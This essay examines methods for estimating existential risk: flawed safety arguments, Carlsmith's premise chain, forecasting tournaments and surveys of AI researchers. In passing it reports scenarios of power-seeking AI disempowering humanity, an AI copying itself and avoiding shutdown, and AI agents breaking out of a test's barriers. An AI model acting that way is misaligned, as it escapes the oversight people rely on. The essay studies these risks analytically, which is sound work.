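Once the report's estimate of the risk is low enough, lowering it further has almost no effect on the overall probability, but the reader's guess at the risk if the report is flawed can change that probability by orders of magnitude. If the report's estimate is one in ten, allowing for a flaw makes little difference.

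The same formula lowers estimates close to 100%. If someone thinks Yampolskiy's case for 99.99% has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 50% if it were, they should put the overall risk at about 99.5%. The estimated chance of survival then rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Because many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, though they accept that physicists may make fewer of them.

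They also recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out reactions in lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. As for calculations, hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill the patient.

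The risk if the reasoning is flawed is much harder to estimate. For the Shuttle, an outsider could have used the record of other rockets. If she had given the managers' reasoning a one in four chance of being wrong, and assumed a failure rate of one in 25 if it was, she would have reached the engineers' estimate of one in 100. This method doesn't work for an event with no comparable cases.

### The collider reports

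Physicists faced this difficulty when members of the public asked whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. People feared that a collision would create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. They also feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the planet.

The main reply was that high-energy particle collisions already happen in nature. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, some with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would produce. They concluded that such collisions can't be dangerous, because those bodies still exist.

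Physicists had used a version of this argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York, putting the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the calculation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

Five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument was flawed because, as with humanity's long history, only survivors can examine the evidence. They corrected for this using models of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

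Ord and colleagues use this episode as evidence that expert safety arguments can be flawed. It is also slight evidence about the risk when an argument is flawed. The repaired argument gave a lower limit than the original, so a mistake in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is a danger, though one example can't show how often flaws are harmless.

Ord and colleagues asked how low the remaining inputs would have to be for the LHC if society accepted, for illustration, 1,000 expected deaths from it. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of a flaw in the physicists' safety case multiplied by the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, but they also conceded that people have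 very little idea what that risk is. The calculation shows that the physicists' case depended on a judgment about that risk, but it does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the possible losses cancel out. They also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

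Adding arguments can reduce the chance that they all fail. In a 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, stable black holes should still keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have got stuck long ago in the Earth, which has survived. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had a one in 100 chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail one time in a million.

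But arguments, like pumps, can share a cause of failure. Mangano was also one of the five physicists who wrote the LHC safety review. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, never presented that group as independent. The paper describes all five as CERN theorists, although the review lists a different affiliation for one of them. This doesn't make their physics wrong, but people who work closely together are more likely to overlook the same thing.

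According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but Mangano put it at less than one in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A reader who sees even a one in a trillion chance that his argument is flawed can't get close to that figure unless she thinks a disaster would be vanishingly unlikely even if it were flawed. The Earth has survived since the LHC began colliding protons in 2009, but survival would have been almost as likely if the risk had been one in a million.

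### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a chain of this kind to estimate the risk from AI. The paper considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them. Carlsmith's credence in each premise assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the credences even though the premises aren't independent.

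| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
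| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in the updated report which premises had changed, but modest changes to several of them could have produced the increase. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

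Carlsmith's argument is an event tree with one path to disaster, but none of its probabilities comes from a count of cases. Rasmussen's team had failure records for valves and pumps, while Carlsmith drew on forecasts of AI progress for his first premise and on arguments about incentives and safety for most of the rest. Price regards this as a difference of degree, because Feynman's engineers hadn't run large statistical trials either and analysts often have to base probabilities on experts' opinions. The difference is still large, because NASA's engineers could look at thousands of rocket launches, and the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had designed the part that failed.

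One objection to the method is that adding steps tends to lower the answer. People are reluctant to say they are 99% sure of anything, and an analyst who never goes above 90% on any step will get at most 35% from ten steps and 12% from twenty, however strong the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also judge a premise without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be strong evidence that they were hard to control, and the credence in premise 5 should reflect it.

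Carlsmith replies that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who gives a single probability for an AI catastrophe may forget that people must first choose to build and use the dangerous systems. As a check, he compressed his six-step argument into three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he already knew the first result and had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter. An estimate from someone who had never seen the six-step version would be a better test.

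A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for other ways AI systems might seize power.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

In 2022, the health economist Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that multiplying a single probability for each step gives a misleading picture. He found only one model of AI risk with a probability for every step, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews that had put different numbers into it. He then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's six steps. He asked them to assume that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide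 range of tasks). Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that this AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe.

Bates next picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. A single low answer makes the product low whatever the other five are, because multiplying by a probability can never raise it. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results.

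Readers objected to the geometric mean, and a smaller example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the experts are evenly split between 10% and 90% on the probability of each. Choosing an answer at random for each step gives four equally likely combinations.

| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
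| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The ordinary average of the results is 25%, the same as the product of the two average answers, 50% and 50%. So replacing single numbers with distributions has not lowered the average. Bates instead converted the probabilities to odds, took their geometric mean and converted that back to a probability, which gives 12.5% here. If the four combinations are equally likely to be correct, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth $25, and anyone who sells it for $12.50 should expect to lose money.

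The formula from Ord and colleagues also uses an ordinary average, weighted by how likely the argument is to be sound. A geometric mean would bring the answer in their example back down to about one in a billion, and the possible flaw would make almost no difference.

The geometric mean has better support as a way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. Forecasters had used it that way to criticise Rodriguez's average for nuclear war. Bates could say that he was combining forecasts too, but he also described his 5,000 results as possible worlds with different levels of risk, and someone who doesn't know which world she is in should use the ordinary average. Bates said that average would be perhaps around 15%, while one reader calculated just under 10% from his simulations, and both figures are at least six times his headline estimate.

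His random mixing of answers causes another problem. In the example, suppose that the experts who say 10% to one question also say 10% to the other, and the rest say 90% to both. Then the experts' own answers give only 1% or 81%, which average 41%. Random mixing adds combinations that no expert holds, with a low answer to one question and a high answer to the other, and these reduce the average to 25%. Bates warned that his method was "incredibly brittle" when answers to different questions were related. He also acknowledged that he had tested only one basic model, and that his result reflected the beliefs of the people he surveyed.

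Bates cared more about the spread of estimates than their average, and the objection doesn't undermine that part of his work. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts differed from the full group mostly over whether an AI system that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. The experts' average was 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. Studying that step would help narrow the range of estimates more than studying whether companies will have incentives to build AI, which nearly everyone in the survey accepted.

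### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent researchers have focused on what the chains leave out and where their inputs come from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kay and King's problem of outcomes that nobody has imagined. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those imagined but not seen, and those nobody has thought of. One team would write detailed scenarios to move catastrophes from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and damage. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematical model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total risk depends on both the rate and the sizes of the losses.

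Carpenter and colleagues take their precedent from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium through central Atlanta and to estimate what they would have to pay. The insurers could do this because they know what buildings they cover and what medical care costs. But the question that Carpenter and colleagues quote covers only the losses if the bomb explodes. It is a precedent for estimating the damage from an imagined event, which is easier for underwriters than estimating its probability.

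Detailed scenarios can also distort probability estimates. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason, although an invasion was only one possible cause. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain excessive pessimism by making people examine how a disaster would unfold. That may happen with careful underwriters, but Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that detail could also make people more pessimistic.

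Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on the risks that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons, or lose control of it in certain ways. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the methods used for reactors will transfer to AI without major changes. An engineer can list most of the ways a cooling system might fail because she knows its parts and what it is for. But general-purpose AI systems do many different jobs in settings that their developers can't fully anticipate, and nobody can tell from a diagram why they behave as they do.

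The workshop paper compares two proposals. In one, analysts write scenarios and estimate the probability and harm of each step. In the other, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each probability can depend on several others. Analysts can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. If a test showed that an AI system was better at finding software flaws, they could recalculate the chance of every later stage of a cyberattack. The network handles related steps better than Bates's method, but it requires many more probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note how hard it is to get well-calibrated ones from experts. They leave open how to validate such models and who should maintain them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

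In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe separate pathways to disaster, including AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, people misusing them and companies racing to deploy them. Each pathway gets a score that depends on factors such as the system's abilities, its access to the outside world and the weakness of the safeguards. They assign no numbers to these factors and give no probability of a catastrophe. They write that the scores "provide no calibrated mapping" to that probability.

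Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplying every factor together, because a single zero would make the whole risk zero, even though an AI system with no ability to act on its own could still help a person do terrible harm. They would instead multiply the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe by the chance that it leads to a permanent loss, such as extinction, and then add the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. To use invented figures, if a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of then causing permanent loss, an analyst who considered only catastrophes would report a 2% risk. Adding a 3% chance of permanent loss by another route brings the total to 5%.

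The fourth premise in Carlsmith's estimate requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. His six steps therefore don't cover a case in which people gradually and peacefully hand over so many decisions to AI that they can never take them back.

To turn scores like these into probabilities, researchers would need to know how often each step leads to the next. The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence about whether AI agents can get past the barriers around a test. Nobody has comparable evidence about how often such an incident grows into a catastrophe or how often humanity recovers.

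## Surveys and tournaments that ask people for a number

When nobody has counted how often a step happens, researchers who want its probability have to ask people to estimate it. Structured ways of asking are called elicitation, and they range from questionnaires to tournaments that last for months. Bates surveyed 42 people. Larger surveys have reached thousands, and their results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

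### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the two groups as rival authorities on the future, because the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-range forecasts and the experts understood the dangers.

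Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and the institute later mixed the teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the design rewarded people for their own accuracy and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

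The Forecasting Research Institute could grade short-range questions once the answers were known, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to someone who reports her true credence. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute couldn't grade forecasts for 2100 this way, so it also asked participants to predict the others' median forecasts and rewarded those who came close.

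Rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts gave them a reason to take each other's views seriously, but no financial incentive to be right about extinction. A forecaster who was sure that everyone else was wrong would still have earned the most by accurately predicting the others' forecasts. Participants who were strongly concerned about AI tended to overestimate the other participants' long-range forecasts.

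The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe is when more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and extinction is when fewer than 5,000 people are left. The last column shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that danger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 2 |
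| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups were further apart on catastrophes from AI than on those from other dangers, as we would expect if AI forecasts were unusually scattered. For extinction, however, the ratio between the groups' medians was about the same for AI as for nuclear war, and more than ten times as large for engineered pathogens. AI does have the widest gap in percentage points, partly because both groups gave it the highest chance of causing extinction. So people disagree a lot about extinction from any of these causes, and only part of the disagreement is specific to AI. The comparison is rough because the tournament had far fewer experts on nuclear war and biology than on AI, and a few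 people could have moved the expert medians on those two subjects.

Dividing each group's estimate for extinction by its estimate for catastrophe gives the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For AI, that chance is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. For engineered pathogens, it is about 1% and 33%. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. They suggest that the groups disagreed about AI mainly over whether it would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and about pathogens mainly over whether such a disaster would go on to kill everyone else.

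The institute later surveyed a larger group of specialists for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). It asked 110 nuclear experts and a group of superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median was 4.5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. The two groups differed by a factor of four or five even though scholars have studied nuclear strategy for eighty years.

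The superforecasters' nuclear figures don't fit together well either. Their 1% chance of ten million deaths by 2045 is about 0.05% a year if spread evenly over time. Their XPT forecast of 4% by 2100 also comes to about 0.05% a year, but it was for a war that kills around 800 million people, which should be considerably less likely. The institute asked in different years and the groups weren't identical, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but a reader can't safely combine medians from the two studies.

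### How the wording changes the answer

The XPT's organisers also asked members of the public about human extinction caused by AI. People who answered with a percentage had a median of 5%. Others gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

The organisers changed the response format and the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change caused the difference in answers. Either could have. People who answer in percentages seldom go below 1%, and someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it looks small. Examples of rare events give people something to compare with, and a respondent who has just read about odds of one in several hundred thousand may judge extinction against them. An experiment with four groups, one for each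 combination of format and examples, would separate the two effects.

Whichever change mattered, most of these people probably had no settled estimate before they read the question. A percentage box can push answers too high, but examples of freak accidents can push them too low, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better.

This result concerns the public and doesn't show how much the same changes would affect an expert's answer. But experts are sensitive to wording too. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. When the survey asked about machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the estimated date for a 50% chance was 2042. When it asked about people being able to automate every occupation, the date was 2098.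 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the survey, reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. The definitions aren't identical, but it is hard to see how machines could be better and cheaper at every task for 56 years before anyone could automate every job.

The extinction question shows a similar effect. In the 2023 round, researchers asked about AI advances in general gave a median of 5% for extinction or a comparable loss of human power. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, although that is only one way AI advances could cause it. The forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about an invasion of Poland made the same mistake in 1982. Mentioning a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine.

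### Two months of argument

The two groups in the XPT ended almost as far apart as they had started, even though the design rewarded persuasion. One possible reason is that they had dozens of questions to answer and too little time for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that gave AI much more attention. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about two months reading and arguing. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants, who were all experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters.

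Neither side changed its view much. The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely new technologies had caused disasters on this scale, and expected people to respond to early harm before it became irreversible. The worried participants put more weight on arguments about what a very capable system might do if its goals differed from ours.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was therefore about things they didn't expect to observe this decade.

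The two groups agreed much more about a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. But this question also covered more kinds of harm, including a large fall in population and very low well-being among those who remained. As in the experiment on the public, two things changed at once, so the sceptics may have expected disaster to come later or to be milder.

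### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments rely on small groups of volunteers, but AI Impacts has tried to reach everyone who publishes at the main AI conferences. For its December 2024 survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

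The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Someone who expects machines to take over peacefully in 300 years could answer 90% and still think Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade is far too high.

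The researchers' median answer was 10% and their mean was 18.3%. A quarter said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean had risen only slightly from 16.2%. People like round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%, and a small shift in opinion near the middle can be enough to cause the jump. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% rose from roughly 40% in 2023 to 51% in December 2024.

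Nine in ten of the invited researchers didn't reply. If they had all put the risk below 10%, the share at or above that level would have been about 5%, instead of the 51% found among those who replied. A bias that extreme is unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter. In a discussion of the previous round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. On the 2024 figures, the median would then fall well below 10%, but about 26% of everyone invited would still put the risk at 10% or more.

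Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. The organisers had compared response rates across groups of researchers that year and found them similar in most groups. This makes bias from differences in background less likely, but they couldn't check whether people worried about extinction were more likely to reply, because a mailing list doesn't show who is worried. Staff at frontier AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at these conferences than they used to. It isn't obvious whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

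Self-selection can strongly affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% range. Slightly different wording may explain some of these high answers, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to be more worried than most.

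Other surveys have asked about priorities and give a very different impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry when they could answer in their own words, behind misuse, misinformation and jobs. This is compatible with the AI Impacts findings, because a person can believe in a 10% chance of disaster at some unspecified time and worry more about fraud next year. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

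AI Impacts' figures were also 21 months old when it published them, and opinion may have changed in that time. In December 2024, 34% of its respondents favoured slower progress than the current pace and 34% favoured faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. The two surveys may have offered different options and sampled different groups, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the change.

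### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them to forecast, under two scenarios, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the XPT. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians.

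| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Even the figure for the rapid scenario is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. The institute recruited a different set of people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

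Splitting the question by scenario makes it clearer what an estimate depends on. A panelist also has to say how likely each scenario is to turn these figures into an overall probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported its experts' answers on this. An early LEAP report gave 23% as the average expert's probability that progress would be rapid by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could be almost certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal helped point out the error, and the institute then corrected the wording.

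The median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some experts who gave high ratios argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster, including war and disease. If an AI system helps someone build a virus, the risk could count towards both the AI total and the pandemic total, so adding up forecasts for separate dangers could count it twice.

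Superforecasters rated smaller AI disasters as more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' date. If the superforecasters in the XPT thought along similar lines, their low estimates for extinction reflect a belief that people will contain the damage rather than that AI will remain weak. Several LEAP forecasters gave this reason, saying that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a tenth of humanity died.

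Studies define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views between them. Its 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. The study's probabilities are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by the same date, but its examples of a catastrophic outcome include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which LEAP would put in the same category as an accident that killed 50 people.

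The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which started in 2026 with Tetlock's involvement, uses AI forecasters to estimate the chances of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. He thinks it helps to include small losses, because people can observe them and may learn something about larger ones. But inferring the chances of large losses from small ones has the same weakness as extending a curve from small epidemics to large ones.

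### What the median measures

A survey's median describes its respondents' answers. AI Impacts' median of 10% means that at least half of its respondents gave 10% or less and at least half gave 10% or more. Anyone who uses it as an estimate of the risk needs a reason to think that the respondents' errors cancel out.

Sometimes the guesses that are too high roughly balance those that are too low. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair in Plymouth. The median was 1,207 pounds, and the correct answer was 1,198. Most of the visitors had seen the animal, and many knew about cattle.

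Errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each person's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

If ρ is zero, the variance is σ²/*n*, and averaging 1,580 answers removes almost all of the error. If ρ is 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance never falls below a quarter of σ² however many people answer. Averaging all 1,580 answers would then reduce the variance about as much as averaging four answers with independent errors. If everybody's estimate is also too high or too low by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that part of the error. Galton could compare his result with the ox's actual weight, but nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of extinction, since that would require knowing how wrong each forecaster is.

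Language models are an extreme case of agreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. If agreement were a sign of accuracy, the models' answers would deserve more trust than the researchers'.

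But the models were trained on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, forecasters, researchers or similar authorities. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect an average of what people have written, combined with how developers trained the models to respond. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, which simple copying doesn't obviously explain, though price is only a rough measure of ability. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook may have a similar problem, since adding another AI forecaster with much the same training would add little new evidence.

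When Kauk repeated a question, a model often gave a different answer. On a scale from 0, where all the variation is noise, to 1, where it all comes from lasting differences between models and settings, a single answer scored 0.54 and the average of five scored 0.85. Averaging therefore gives a much better measure of what a model tends to answer, but it doesn't show whether that answer is right.

People are more independent than language models, as the wide scatter of their answers suggests, but they also borrow from one another. For example, nuclear estimates passed from Hellman through Barrett and colleagues to Rodriguez and then to Scoblic. Researchers who estimate AI risk have often read the same few arguments, and none of them has seen how a system much more capable than people behaves. A team that discusses its forecasts may correct a member's arithmetic, or it may talk everyone into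 the same mistake. That is a good reason to collect forecasts before people talk to each other, as the XPT did.

The choice of average also matters. A reader who thinks that each of AI Impacts' respondents is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 18.3%, for the same reason as with Bates's simulated results. The median, 10%, is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, which helps if she suspects that people wrote 100% to make a point. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean of the odds, but it doesn't work here because the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A single 0% makes the result zero, and a single 100% makes it infinite. An analyst could first replace the zeros with a small probability, but the result would depend on whether she chose one in a thousand or one in 15 million.

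## Whether forecasts of rare events can be checked

Researchers test probability forecasts by comparing them with what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have been right, or the true chance may have been one in a million. To find out which, researchers have to grade her on many questions. They can use those grades to judge her forecast of human extinction only if her skill on those questions carries over to it.

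### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, without being useful. Suppose Ann and Beth answer the same ten questions, and two of the ten events happen. Ann gives every event a 20% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but she hasn't separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Beth gives 50% to four events, including the two that happen, and 1% to the other six. She is about as well calibrated as ten questions can show, and her forecasts are much more informative.

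The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ann's is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16, and Beth's is 0.10. Somebody who always answered 50% would get 0.25.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and Ann averages 0.50 and Beth 0.28. Both rules are proper, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If Ann believes an event has a 20% chance, she expects a Brier score of 0.16 when she reports 20%, and 0.17 when she reports 10% or 30%.

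The two rules treat rare events very differently.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, whether or not the event occurs. The log score distinguishes them clearly only if the event occurs, and it then gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0%.

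### Political questions a few months ahead

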